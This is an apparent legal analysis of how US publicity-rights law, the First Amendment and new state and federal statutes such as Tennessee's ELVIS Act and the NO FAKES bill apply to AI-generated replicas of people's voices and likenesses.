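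An amusing script would not protect the advert. A film company may use someone's name to promote a protected film about that person, but the drink is not a work about the singer. If a user made a fake drink advert that mocked celebrity endorsements and sold nothing, most courts would treat it much like the political satire.

The transformative use test protects the satire less securely than it should. If the video shows the politician giving a speech in a legislature, a lawyer could argue that the digital politician is doing what the real one does, as the digital Ryan Hart was. The stronger argument is that the invented words are the satirist's own expression. Mosk listed both heavy-handed lampooning and subtle social criticism as forms of transformation. But the satirist would still have to win that argument in court, while there would be very little to dispute under *Rogers*.

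### When realism counts against a work

People usually want an AI replica because it looks or sounds exactly like someone. Under the transformative use test, that literal likeness is a reason to deny free speech protection, even though satire and historical drama can need it too.

A California trial judge reached an awkward result by applying this logic to *Feud*, a television drama about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued its makers at age 100 over her portrayal by Catherine Zeta-Jones, which took up less than 17 minutes of the 392-minute series. Her expert valued the use of her identity at between $1.38 million and $2.1 million. The producers admitted that they had tried to make her appearance as real as possible, so the judge saw nothing transformative and let her publicity claim proceed.

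In *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018), the California Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's ruling. It pointed out that, under the ruling's reasoning, "the more realistic the portrayal, the more actionable the expressive work would be." Every accurate biography would then need its subject's permission. The court held that a person portrayed in a book, play, film or television programme has no right to control or veto the portrayal, whether or not producers customarily pay for consent. It also doubted that a television drama is a "product" under section 3344, but did not decide the question.

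The California Court of Appeal then held that *Feud* would pass the transformative use test anyway. De Havilland's character took up only 4.2% of the series, and the series' value came mainly from its writers, director and cast. The court thought the test made sense for merchandise but noted that lower courts had struggled to apply it to films and plays. Twenty-two law professors had told the court they had serious reservations about using the test to decide a constitutional question. In *Feud lawsuit foiled, but questions about transformativeness remain*, Tushnet (2018) asked whether the court's broad statements about creators also applied to sketch artists and game designers. The sketch artist Saderup and the game company Electronic Arts also sold expressive work, but they lost their cases.

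AI makes that inconsistency harder to ignore. If the producers of a similar series replaced Zeta-Jones with a digital de Havilland, the script and the historical subject would be the same, so the court's main reasoning should still protect the series. The court's second reason would be weaker, because an actor's interpretation would no longer separate the character from the real person. Yet viewers would learn just as much about Hollywood.

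It seems more useful to distinguish portraying a person from using their replica as a performer. A film about a singer's career has the singer as its subject and needs a recognisable portrayal to tell the story. If a producer instead casts the singer's replica as a detective in an unrelated thriller, the producer gets a famous performer without paying one. The transformative use test can reverse the strength of the two films' claims to free speech protection. The detective is a new fictional character in a new setting, which favours protection, while the biography shows the singer on stage, where the singer became famous.

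The harm in the thriller is substitution, meaning that the replica replaces work the person would otherwise sell. White relied on this idea in *Zacchini*, and Mosk used it to explain why parody is usually harmless. In 1981, a federal court in New Jersey relied on a similar idea when it ruled against an Elvis Presley impersonator, whose show it considered mere imitation that "does not really have its own creative component". A synthetic album in the singer's voice would be a stronger case of substitution than any impersonator's show.

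Substitution cannot replace the existing tests entirely. Mosk declined to make market effect a separate part of his test, partly because the argument can be circular. Anyone who makes money from a likeness has found a market for it, and the celebrity can always claim that money. De Havilland's expert did roughly this by pricing the use of her identity in *Feud*. Courts would need evidence that the plaintiff, or people in a similar position, actually sell the kind of performance the replica provides.

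American courts are reluctant to tell speakers that they could have made their point another way. In a 1979 case about a fictional film of Rudolph Valentino's life, California's Chief Justice Rose Bird rejected the argument that the producers could have avoided using his name. A supporter of stricter rules might make a similar argument about replicas, since satirists can draw cartoons or hire impressionists instead. Most criticism would still be possible without replicas, but some jokes depend on realism, for example when a satirist wants to show how easily a politician's slogans could turn into something absurd.

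Some viewers will believe a realistic satire, especially after other people repost it without its title. That is a serious objection, but it concerns deception rather than the taking of commercial value.

### Whether AI output is speech, and whose

Every test so far assumes that the defendant's work is speech. With AI, plaintiffs can challenge that assumption. A company that claims First Amendment protection for its app's output needs three premises:

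1. The output is the kind of thing that the First Amendment covers.
2. Somebody with free speech rights is expressing it or wants to receive it.
3. The company may rely on that person's rights in its own defence.

The first premise is fairly strong for pictures, songs and text. The Supreme Court extended full protection to video games in 2011, and has said that abstract paintings and nonsense verse are protected although they convey no clear message. Opponents argue that all those works came from people who meant to express something, while software that selects the next word or pixel from statistical patterns has no such intention. On this view, its output may not be anyone's speech, even if it resembles speech.

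A federal judge in Florida took this objection seriously in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that offers artificial characters. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She allowed the company to raise the issue again with more evidence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

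*Garcia* is weak authority against the user who makes the political satire. No person had planned the chatbot's replies in that case, whereas the satirist thinks of the joke, describes it, chooses among the results and publishes one, using the app much as a photographer uses a camera. The argument is weaker for someone who types "buddy guy" into Suno and accepts whatever song comes back, because that user has contributed only a name and nearly everything expressive in the song comes from elsewhere.

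An AI developer might argue that its model's output is the developer's own expression, because it chooses the training data, adjusts the model's behaviour and writes rules about what the model may produce. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social network expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but doubted whether the same would be true if a company left those decisions to an AI system that judged content for itself. A developer makes an expressive choice when it writes a rule against insulting religious groups, but it is harder to say that the developer has expressed a particular video of a singer that none of its employees foresaw.

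Claiming the output as its own speech could also weaken Suno's other defences. Suno says that a prompt is the user's act, which helps it deny having used a musician's identity. If Suno also called the resulting song its own expression, it would be admitting a large part in making the imitation. That admission would also weaken any defence under Section 230, which covers only information that someone else provides.

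Companies can avoid this conflict by relying on their users' First Amendment rights, which cover receiving speech as well as producing it. Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. This seems the best basis for company B to defend the satire. If a state could punish B for producing lawful political videos, it could silence satirists without suing them. The argument does not help B with the drink advert, because the user had no right to publish it either.

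Even if a court accepted all three premises, the company would still have to pass the tests described above. Saderup and the makers of the football games lost even though their works were speech.

### Whether a law against replicas is content-based

The new replica laws raise a similar issue before any particular video reaches a court. A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message is content-based, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Replica laws are arguably content-based because they apply only to depictions of real people, and nobody can tell whether a video contains a replica without examining what it depicts.

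A state could argue that a law restricting digital replicas is content-neutral because it applies whether a video praises or insults the person it depicts. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an Austin, Texas, ordinance was content-neutral on its face even though officials had to read a sign to apply it. The ordinance distinguished signs that advertise things on the same premises from signs that advertise things elsewhere.

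*Vidal v. Elster* (2024) is a closer comparison and supports the opposing view, that likeness rules are content-based. A man wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark, but federal law forbids registering a living person's name without consent. The Supreme Court held that this rule does not favour any viewpoint but is content-based, because it depends on whether the mark contains a person's name. A rule that depends on whether a video contains a person's face or voice looks content-based for the same reason.

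Even so, the Court upheld the trademark rule without applying strict scrutiny, relying on a long history of restrictions on using other people's names in trademarks. Supporters of replica laws could cite New York's 1903 statute and the 1905 *Pavesich* decision as evidence of a comparable history. But that history mostly concerns adverts, and the *Vidal* ruling was limited to trademark registration. Refusing to register a trademark does not stop anybody from speaking. The ruling would support a law against fake endorsements much better than a law against all realistic depictions without consent.

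Exceptions for news and satire, such as those in several state replica statutes, reduce the amount of protected speech at risk. But they also require a judge to decide whether a video is satire, which makes the law depend more on content. A legislature can partly avoid this problem by defining the harm narrowly, for instance as selling a replica's performance in place of the real person's. The law would then protect a specific economic interest, like the one in *Zacchini*.

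### The election deepfake cases

Political deepfake laws have provided the first substantial court tests of restrictions on realistic AI depictions. These laws aim to protect voters from deception and do not create publicity rights, but they apply to the same kind of material as political satire.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advert that used an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice to ridicule her, and Elon Musk reposted it on X. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". California enacted two relevant laws that September. Kohls challenged the legislation in court, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble.

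AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who posted or reposted certain deceptive election deepfakes, and it required labels on satire and parody. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of the law in October 2024, saying it acted like "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, and on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen. Mendez also thought people harmed by a deepfake already had narrower remedies, including defamation and privacy claims. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment.

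According to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025), AB 2655 would have made social networks remove deepfakes of political candidates that users reported close to an election. The challengers argued that this would "severely chill important political speech" and that the law treated platforms as publishers of their users' posts, contrary to Section 230. California replied that the deepfakes were harmful lies without constitutional protection. Judge Mendez struck down AB 2655 on 5 August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, without deciding the free speech argument.

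The First Amendment ruling on AB 2839 would help the user who makes the satire, whatever legal claim the politician brings. It would not help the seller of the drink, because AB 2839 restricted political speech and the advert proposes a sale. The Section 230 ruling depends on AB 2655 not being an intellectual property law. Many courts regard the right of publicity as intellectual property, so a platform could not automatically rely on that ruling against a publicity claim.

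Minnesota went further by making some political deepfakes a crime. According to FindLaw, its 2023 law applies within 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after absentee voting begins. A first offence can bring up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence within five years up to five years in prison. X challenged the law in court under the First Amendment and Section 230.

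On 2 December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 part because X lacked standing, meaning it had not shown a real or likely injury that would entitle it to sue. She found no sign that X would itself share deepfakes with the reckless disregard needed to violate the law. The First Amendment part survived, but she had put it on hold.

| Law | Main target | First Amendment challenge | Section 230 challenge |
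|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | People who post or repost election deepfakes | Succeeded in August 2025 | Not the basis of the ruling |
| California AB 2655 | Large online platforms | Not decided | Succeeded in August 2025 |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Anyone who knowingly spreads a covered deepfake | On hold in December 2025 | Dismissed because X lacked standing |

Kohls had also challenged Minnesota's law, together with a state legislator. Provinzino rejected their request in January 2025. She held that Kohls lacked standing because nobody would reasonably mistake his parody videos for real ones, so the law did not threaten him. FindLaw reported that this ruling was under appeal. Her reading protects crude or clearly labelled satire, but satirists whose imitations are good enough to fool people still risk prosecution.

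## State laws on digital replicas and voice

Several states have revised their publicity laws to protect people imitated by AI systems. Tennessee, a centre of the American music industry, passed an especially broad law in March 2024. Other states have since passed narrower versions or taken a different approach, so the same AI-generated voice can be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

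Tennessee's 1984 publicity statute covered names, photographs and likenesses, but not voices. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, added voices from 1 July 2024. *House Bill No. 2091* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2024) defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or "a simulation" of it. Covering simulations avoids the problem in *Midler*, where the court limited the word "voice" in California's statute to the singer's own voice. The Act does not require fame, so it gives private individuals the same right as celebrities.

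The definition does not mention computers. *Suspicious Minds*, a commentary by the law firm Dickinson Wright, says the definition may therefore cover human imitators such as cover bands. A tribute singer who mimics a living star on stage, knowing that the star has not agreed, seems to fit the wording. Rothman's online guide, the Right of Publicity Roadmap, says it is unclear whether the Act extends beyond deceptive imitations that sound authentic.

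The Act allows lawsuits over three kinds of conduct:

1. Knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness for advertising, selling or fundraising without prior consent.
2. Making someone's voice or likeness available to the public, for instance by publishing or performing it, while knowing that the person did not authorise this.
3. Supplying technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, again while knowing that authorisation is missing.

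Only the advertising rule expressly requires a commercial purpose, so the rule on making a voice public could cover a song like the 2023 imitation of Drake and The Weeknd even if its maker earned nothing.

Under the ELVIS Act, pictures may receive less protection than voices. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which marks the changes on the older statute, shows that the legislature kept the definition of "likeness" as "the use of an image of an individual for commercial purposes". If a court applies this definition literally, someone who posts an AI recording of a singer for fun may be liable, while someone who posts a silent AI video of the same singer may not be. The legislature probably did not intend this difference. Under the interpretation in Rothman's guide, the new rules apply regardless of commercial context, but a defendant could reasonably rely on the definition.

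The Act exempts news, comment, satire, parody, fleeting uses and adverts for exempt works. It also exempts the portrayal of people as themselves in a film or other audiovisual work, unless the work is intended to mislead viewers into thinking it is an authentic recording in which the person took part, and does mislead them. A drama like *Feud* that used a digital replica of de Havilland could therefore be exempt if viewers understood that she had not performed in it.

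Each of these exceptions applies only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". A satirist who relies on one may therefore still have to win the constitutional argument, and it is uncertain which test applies. News organisations also have less certain protection than before, because the older statute exempted news without that condition.

The Act allows a record company to enforce an artist's rights if the company has an exclusive recording contract with the artist or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. This solves the problem that Haelan, the chewing gum company, had faced, without requiring the artist to transfer the publicity right. It also helps singers who cannot afford a lawsuit. But the clause does not require the company to consult the artist, and it has no rule for dividing any award. The artist can normally prevent a claim by authorising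 the replica, unless they have already assigned the right, which the Act makes "freely assignable".

A successful plaintiff can recover actual losses and the defendant's profits, and a court can order the defendant to stop. The Act sets no minimum award, and it provides for legal fees and triple damages only when the victim is a member of the armed forces. The neighbour could therefore stop the drink advert but might receive very little money.

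Unauthorised use is also a misdemeanour. The criminal provision refers to the whole subsection, which now covers all three kinds of conduct, so a prosecutor could argue that supplying a forbidden tool is also a crime, but a defendant could answer that supplying a tool is not itself a "use".

### The clause on tools

The clause on technology is a primary-purpose test: it makes suppliers liable only for tools aimed mainly at producing particular people's likenesses. Its scope depends on five phrases:

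- **"Distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available"** covers a developer that releases a model and an operator that runs an app. It probably also covers a hosting platform such as Civitai. The clause does not require availability "to the public", as the rule on publishing voices does, so supplying one customer may be enough.
- **"Algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device"** includes almost any form in which a company can offer AI, whether customers download it or use it online.
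- **"Primary purpose or function"** has no definition in the Act. "Purpose" suggests what the supplier designed or marketed the tool to do, and "function" what it does in practice. Because the Act joins them with "or", a tool marketed for harmless work could qualify if customers mainly use it to imitate singers.
- **"A particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness"** excludes invented people. It is less clear whether the tool must focus on one person or can offer many.
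- **"With knowledge"** means knowing that nobody authorised making the photograph, voice or likeness available. This is an awkward requirement, because a company may supply a tool before anyone has used it to make a replica.

Company A's general image model should fall outside the clause. It can depict thousands of famous people, but it also makes landscapes, diagrams and invented faces, so producing real people's likenesses is not its primary purpose. Company B's video app should also fall outside the clause, unless its request logs show that customers mostly ask for real people.

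An app with a menu of 50 unlicensed celebrity voices is much more exposed to liability. The operator chose the celebrities and knows it has no licences. It has only a weak argument that the app's primary purpose is not to produce any one "particular" person's voice because each singer is only a fiftieth of the menu. Accepting that argument would let a company avoid liability for a one-singer app by adding a second singer, and the phrase more naturally distinguishes real, identifiable people from invented ones.

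A general voice-cloning tool is the hardest of these cases. It imitates whoever is speaking in a recording the user uploads, so its function is to produce identifiable people's voices. The company can reply that it has no particular person in mind, and that customers may be cloning their own voices or those of actors they have hired. The case might then depend on the knowledge requirement, because the company usually cannot tell that an upload is unauthorised until someone complains or the recording is obviously of a famous singer. On this reading, the clause would not outlaw the product, but ignoring a well-supported complaint would be risky.

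A fine-tuned add-on that produces only one singer's voice fits the clause best. Anyone who knowingly shares it without the singer's authorisation could be liable, but the developer of the general speech model it was built on probably would not be. If a user does not share the add-on and posts only an advert made with it, the singer would have to rely on the Act's other two rules.

These answers are predictions based on the statute's wording. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that "it remains to be seen" how courts will interpret "primary purpose or function", and neither it nor Dickinson Wright cites a ruling that applies the clause. On lookalikes, Rothman's guide cites a 1993 federal decision under the older statute. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to write contracts that ban unauthorised likenesses and to manage how they market their tools. These steps would help show a lawful purpose,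 but a contract term is weak evidence of a tool's function if most customers ignore it.

### Montana, Illinois and Washington

Montana's *HB 513* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar tool clause with much stricter conditions. It omits "function" and applies only if the supplier has "actual and specific knowledge" that the tool's primary purpose is to produce unauthorised depictions of "the particular, identified individual for commercial use". Each plaintiff therefore seems to need to show that the tool was mainly for depicting them. The app with 50 celebrity voices might escape liability in Montana, as might someone who shares a one-singer add-on for fans to use without payment.

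Under Montana's rule on publishing replicas, liability also requires commercial use and specific knowledge. The rule covers only computer-generated depictions that a reasonable person would believe are genuine. It therefore does not apply to tribute singers, and clearly labelled videos may also fall outside it. A publisher who reasonably believed that the material was not an unauthorised replica does not owe actual damages, although this defence does not mention profits.

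Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act in 2024 through HB 4875. WashU Law's guide *Intellectual Property* describes the amendment as establishing property rights in digitally created voices and likenesses. Suppliers can face secondary liability if they materially contribute to, induce or facilitate someone else's violation after gaining actual knowledge of it. A voice-cloning company could face a claim for continuing to serve one customer it knows is abusive, even if all its other customers clone only themselves. Under Tennessee's tool clause, a court would first have to decide what the tool was mainly for.

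Washington took a third approach by adding a "forged digital likeness" to its existing publicity law. As Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) explains, the image or recording must meet three conditions:

1. It is indistinguishable from a genuine image or recording of the person.
2. It misrepresents the person's appearance, speech or conduct.
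3. It is likely to deceive a reasonable person into believing that it is genuine.

Washington's law took effect in June 2026. It protects people regardless of their fame, home state or the commercial value of their identity, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law*. Cooley reports that the legislature doubled the fixed sum that victims can recover instead of actual damages, from $1,500 to $3,000. Victims of a forged digital likeness can also recover for suffering, humiliation and damage to their reputation.

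Of the laws discussed here, Washington's would probably help the neighbour most. It compensates the kind of injury that Abigail Roberson described in 1902, regardless of what an advertiser would have paid to use her face. Its weakness is that a forged digital likeness must be deceptive, so a video clearly labelled as AI-generated might not count as one. The neighbour could still argue that the video used their ordinary "likeness" without consent.

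### California's new definition of voice

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1111, which adds digital replicas to the meaning of "voice" and "likeness" in section 3344. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) uses an existing definition of a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a real person. The definition applies when the person did not perform or when someone materially altered the person's performance. The change should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws.

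The amendment largely reverses *Midler*'s statutory holding for AI clones. A person whose voice is imitated by software can rely on section 3344 and its $750 minimum award, while someone imitated by a human must still use the judge-made claim. The definition of a replica does not depend on whose recordings trained the software, so a presenter in David Greene's position could argue that a recognisable artificial voice is a replica even if the company based it on a hired actor. But section 3344 still requires knowing use, which should protect a company that created the resemblance accidentally.

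It is unclear how much of this is new. Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025) described SB 683, an earlier amendment, as already extending the statute to digital replicas, and the legislature's summary of SB 1111 uses the word "clarify". Plaintiffs in older cases may argue that section 3344 covered replicas all along, while defendants can ask why the legislature needed to add them. SB 683 did add a useful remedy, since a defendant under a court order to remove a likeness must normally do so within two business days.

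According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1111*, the bill's author, Senator Angelique Ashby, was concerned that gaps in the law on AI deepfakes left victims "with no remedy". The bill only partly addresses that concern. It extends the state's false impersonation crimes to digital replicas but leaves section 3344 limited to commercial uses. A victim of a sexual deepfake would usually need California's separate civil claim for such images. The bill also has no tool clause.

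### Performers' contracts

The laws described so far mainly concern people who use a likeness without permission. California's AB 2602, in force since 1 January 2025, concerns permission that a performer gave in a contract for their services. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) describes its focus as whether contracts that grant replica rights are enforceable. A term allowing a digital replica is unenforceable for new performances if all of these conditions apply:

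1. The replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
2. The contract does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the way the law requires.

AB 2602 gives performers only limited protection against old, broadly worded contracts, because a vague term can still be enforceable if a lawyer properly negotiated it, and a specific term can be enforceable even without a lawyer. The law also does not apply to a stranger who clones the performer's voice. Illinois passed a similar contract law, HB 4762, in 2024, and New York also has one.

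States may adopt more detailed contract rules. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) reports that some state bills would require legal counsel for replica agreements, while others would exempt college athletes' deals.

### Dead performers

California's AB 1836 and New York's S.8391 give heirs more control over digital replicas of dead people in entertainment. Before AB 1836, California's right of publicity for dead people mainly covered products and advertising. The law now also requires consent to use a digital replica in a film, television programme or sound recording. Anyone who uses one without consent is liable for $10,000 or the actual losses, whichever is greater. The protection lasts 70 years after death.

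The exceptions in AB 1836 roughly distinguish portraying a person from using their replica as a performer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1142 (Becker)* (2026) lists documentary, historical and biographical portrayals among them, including works with "some degree of fictionalization". A producer could therefore put a digital Bette Davis in a drama about her life, as long as it did not pass for an authentic recording in which she took part. Casting her replica as a detective in an unrelated thriller would normally require consent.

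New York widened its law in December 2025. Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note* explains that producers need the heirs' consent to use a replica in an audiovisual work, a sound recording or a live musical performance. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), the old definition of a replica covered only "newly created, original" digital performances. The new one includes real performances whose fundamental character has been materially altered, so using altered old footage can also require the heirs' consent.

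New York's law protects only two groups of people after death, according to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026). The first is people domiciled in New York at death whose identity had commercial value then or gained it because they died. The second is performers who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. An ordinary private person's family would probably have no claim.

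### Invented performers in adverts

New York and California also regulate adverts that use an AI-generated person who is not recognisable as anyone real. New York's rule took effect on 9 June 2026 (Associated Press, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, 2026). Anyone who creates an advert and knows that it contains such a "synthetic performer" must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one (Regulatory Oversight, *New York Enacts Laws Requiring Advertising Disclosures and NIL Consent*, 2026). Media companies that only carry the advert are exempt.

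California's SB 1050, signed in September 2026, requires disclosure when an advert "prominently" features a synthetic performer. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the law covers voice-overs and relies on the state's existing false advertising laws for enforcement.

These rules inform consumers but do not give anyone control over a likeness. The drink company may need to label an invented face, but it needs the singer's consent to use the singer's face, even with a label. A company can also mistake a real person's likeness for an invented face, as Shein's accidental lookalike shows. An advertiser may label a face as synthetic in good faith and then hear from someone who recognises it as their own.

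### The Digital Dignity Act

California came close to giving AI companies direct duties over replicas with SB 1142, the Digital Dignity Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in February 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cites the misuse of Grok, including an estimate by *The New York Times* that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.

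The bill's heaviest duties applied to large online platforms with a built-in tool for making replicas of other people. An early version required these platforms to let users revoke access to their replicas at any time and remove videos that others had made with them. Platforms would have had to review reports of unauthorised replicas within 48 hours. City attorneys or the state's attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 per day of violation.

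A "large online platform" was one that distributed content to other people and had more than two million monthly users. Grok on the social network X would have qualified. Company B's app would not have qualified if it only returned videos to the people who requested them. Company B would still have had to ban unlawful replicas in its terms of service and keep certain records for at least 90 days.

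The Senate Judiciary Committee feared that the bill would restrict protected speech, for example because a politician could use the removal right against a satirist's video. The committee relied on the federal ruling against California's election deepfake legislation, but it mistakenly attributed Judge Mendez's free speech reasoning to AB 2655 instead of AB 2839. It was less concerned about Section 230, because a platform's own AI tool generates the content, but it acknowledged that no court had specifically addressed that argument.

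Becker agreed to remove the revocation right and the 48-hour deadline for reviewing reports. The April text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1142* (2026), required platforms to provide a way to report replicas, but they had to remove a replica only if someone submitted a court order. They then had 48 hours to take it down and had to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This answered much of the free speech objection, but the neighbour would have to go to court before the platform had to remove anything.

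CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, opposed the bill unless the Senate amended it. Two groups outside the technology industry, the Motion Picture Association and the campaign group Oakland Privacy, also opposed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee nevertheless approved the amended bill 12–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1142* (2026). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) shows that the committee held the bill back on 14 May. The bill lapsed at the end of the 2025–26 session without a vote by the full Senate.

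### What one national policy cannot satisfy

The main state laws compare as follows. "Losses" means the plaintiff's actual damages.

| Law | Whom it protects | Voice imitation | Conduct covered | Tool suppliers | Main exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Everyone, including the dead for at least 10 years | Yes, probably including human imitators | Advertising, selling and fundraising, or making a voice or likeness public | Liable if the primary purpose or function is to produce particular people's likenesses | News, comment, satire and portrayals of people as themselves, if the First Amendment protects them | Court order, losses and profits |
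| Montana | Residents, and for 20 years after death | Computer-generated only | Publishing a replica for commercial use | Liable if they specifically know of the tool's unlawful commercial purpose | Similar to Tennessee's | Losses and profits |
| Washington | Everyone, and some dead people | Deceptive digital forgeries | Unauthorised use in commerce | No separate clause | Matters of public interest, including satire | Court order, $3,000 or losses, profits, distress and legal fees |
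| Illinois | Everyone, and for 50 years after death | Computer-generated replicas | Commercial use and unauthorised replicas | Liable for helping a violation after learning of it | News, comment and some creative works | Court order, and $1,000 or losses and profits |
| California, living people | Everyone | Computer-generated replicas, expressly from 2027 | Use in products, advertising or selling | No separate clause | News, public affairs, sport and political campaigns | Court order, $750 or losses, profits, and legal fees for the winner |
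| California, dead people | People with commercially valuable identities, for 70 years | Computer-generated replicas | Products and advertising, and replicas in films or recordings | No separate clause | News, satire, documentaries and biographical works | $750 or losses, or $10,000 or losses for replicas in films or recordings |
| New York, living people | Everyone | Yes, on the judge's reading in *Lehrman* | Advertising and trade | No separate clause | News and most creative work | Court order and damages |
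| New York, dead people | Performers and people with commercially valuable identities, for 40 years | Computer-generated replicas | Products and advertising, and replicas in films, recordings or live music | No separate clause | News, satire, documentaries and biographical works | $2,000 or losses, and profits |

A national AI service could comply with most of these prohibitions by refusing to depict any real person without specific written permission, but it would then block political satire that all these states allow. Writing a single rule for every state is much harder if the service permits some replicas.

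Complaint handling is the easiest part of compliance to standardise. Liability under several of the laws depends on what a company knew, so a service that promptly investigates every credible complaint will reduce its risk under all of them.

A clear label may keep a replica outside Montana's law or Washington's new category, because viewers would not take it for a genuine recording. In Tennessee or California, the same label would not excuse an advert that uses a replica of a singer without consent, so a service that labels every replica would still need permission for such adverts.

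A single consent form may not work in every state. Tennessee lets people transfer their publicity rights freely, so a record company may be able to authorise an AI performance under a broad assignment. If that assignment is part of a contract for the singer's services, California's AB 2602 may make it unenforceable there for that performance. The service generating the performance would need to know who now owns the right, what the contract said about replicas, and who advised the singer.

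States protect dead performers for different lengths of time. For an actor who died in 2000, protection ended in 2020 in Montana but lasts until 2040 in New York and 2070 in California. In Tennessee, it can continue for as long as somebody keeps exploiting the actor's identity, and the ELVIS Act counts keeping a recording or film commercially available as exploitation. A service that generates replicas would have to check where the actor lived and whether their work was still on sale, or else apply the longest period everywhere and refuse replicas that some states would allow.

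## The federal NO FAKES bill

Congress could narrow these differences between states by creating a federal right. The leading proposal is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe bill, known as NO FAKES. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), an article by the law firm Manatt, counts four versions in about three years, starting with a 2023 discussion draft. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Chris Coons introduced the latest, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced its text in June and reported the new version on 24 June. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) prints both versions, but only the committee's replacement is still before the Senate.

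The bill would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, whether or not the replica makes money. A replica must be new, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. It must also show something the person did not perform, or materially alter something they did. The definition excludes tribute singers and physical robots dressed to resemble someone.

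### A right that people can license but not sell

Living people could not transfer the right, which addresses Rothman's objection to outright sales. The committee added that creditors could not take the right through bankruptcy or a court order.

People could still license their replicas, but for no more than ten years. The licence would have to be in writing, be signed by the person and describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A child's licence would need court approval and would end after five years or when the child turned eighteen, whichever came first. These rules would not apply where a union's collective agreement already covers replicas.

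If the singer licensed synthetic albums to a record company at the age of 20, the company would need a new agreement to make more of them once the singer turned 30, if not sooner. It could keep selling existing albums, because the bill lets authorised replicas stay in use on the licence's original terms.

The bill would not impose liability for conduct covered by a contract that the parties signed before the bill became law. A television contestant who has already signed away their publicity rights for all future media would therefore gain no new federal claim against a company that relies on that contract.

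After death, the right passes to heirs for ten years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if the person's voice or likeness has had authorised public use in the previous two years. The committee made renewal much easier by counting any commercially available recording or film in which the person is identifiable as such use. The heirs of the actor who died in 2000 could register within 90 days of the law taking effect if the actor's films had recently been on sale, and could keep renewing until 2070. A private person's family would usually get only the first ten years.

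### Publishing a replica and supplying a tool

The first of the two activities the bill forbids is making an unauthorised replica available to the public, for instance by displaying or distributing it. The bill does not forbid creating a replica, so a user who generates the singer's drink advert would not be liable under the bill until they posted it.

Some summaries wrongly suggest that the bill covers creating a replica as well as distributing one. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, writes that it covers those who "produce or distribute" a replica, and the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026) warns that anyone who creates one could be sued. S&P Global (2026) correctly refers to distribution. The committee's edits make it clearer that creation alone isn't covered. The May text gave people control over the use of their voice or likeness "in a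 digital replica", which could have included making one. The new text refers to the use of the replica itself, and the committee also removed "produced" from the exceptions for news and satire.

The bill would therefore not cover Kirkpatrick's secret deepfake. It might also not cover a sexual image that a pupil sends to three classmates, because a court could decide that a small private chat is not "the public".

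The other forbidden activity is offering the public a product or service that meets any one of these descriptions:

1. Its primary design is to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people.
2. It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from producing such replicas.
3. The supplier markets it for producing them, or knows that a business partner does.

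A separate clause of the bill exempts suppliers of all other tools from direct and secondary liability when somebody publishes a replica made with their product. Company A's video model and company B's app both have plenty of other uses, so neither company would owe the singer anything for supplying them, even if B's filter was poor. The clause would not protect B from liability for running a public gallery that displayed the advert, since displaying a video is a different activity from supplying a tool.

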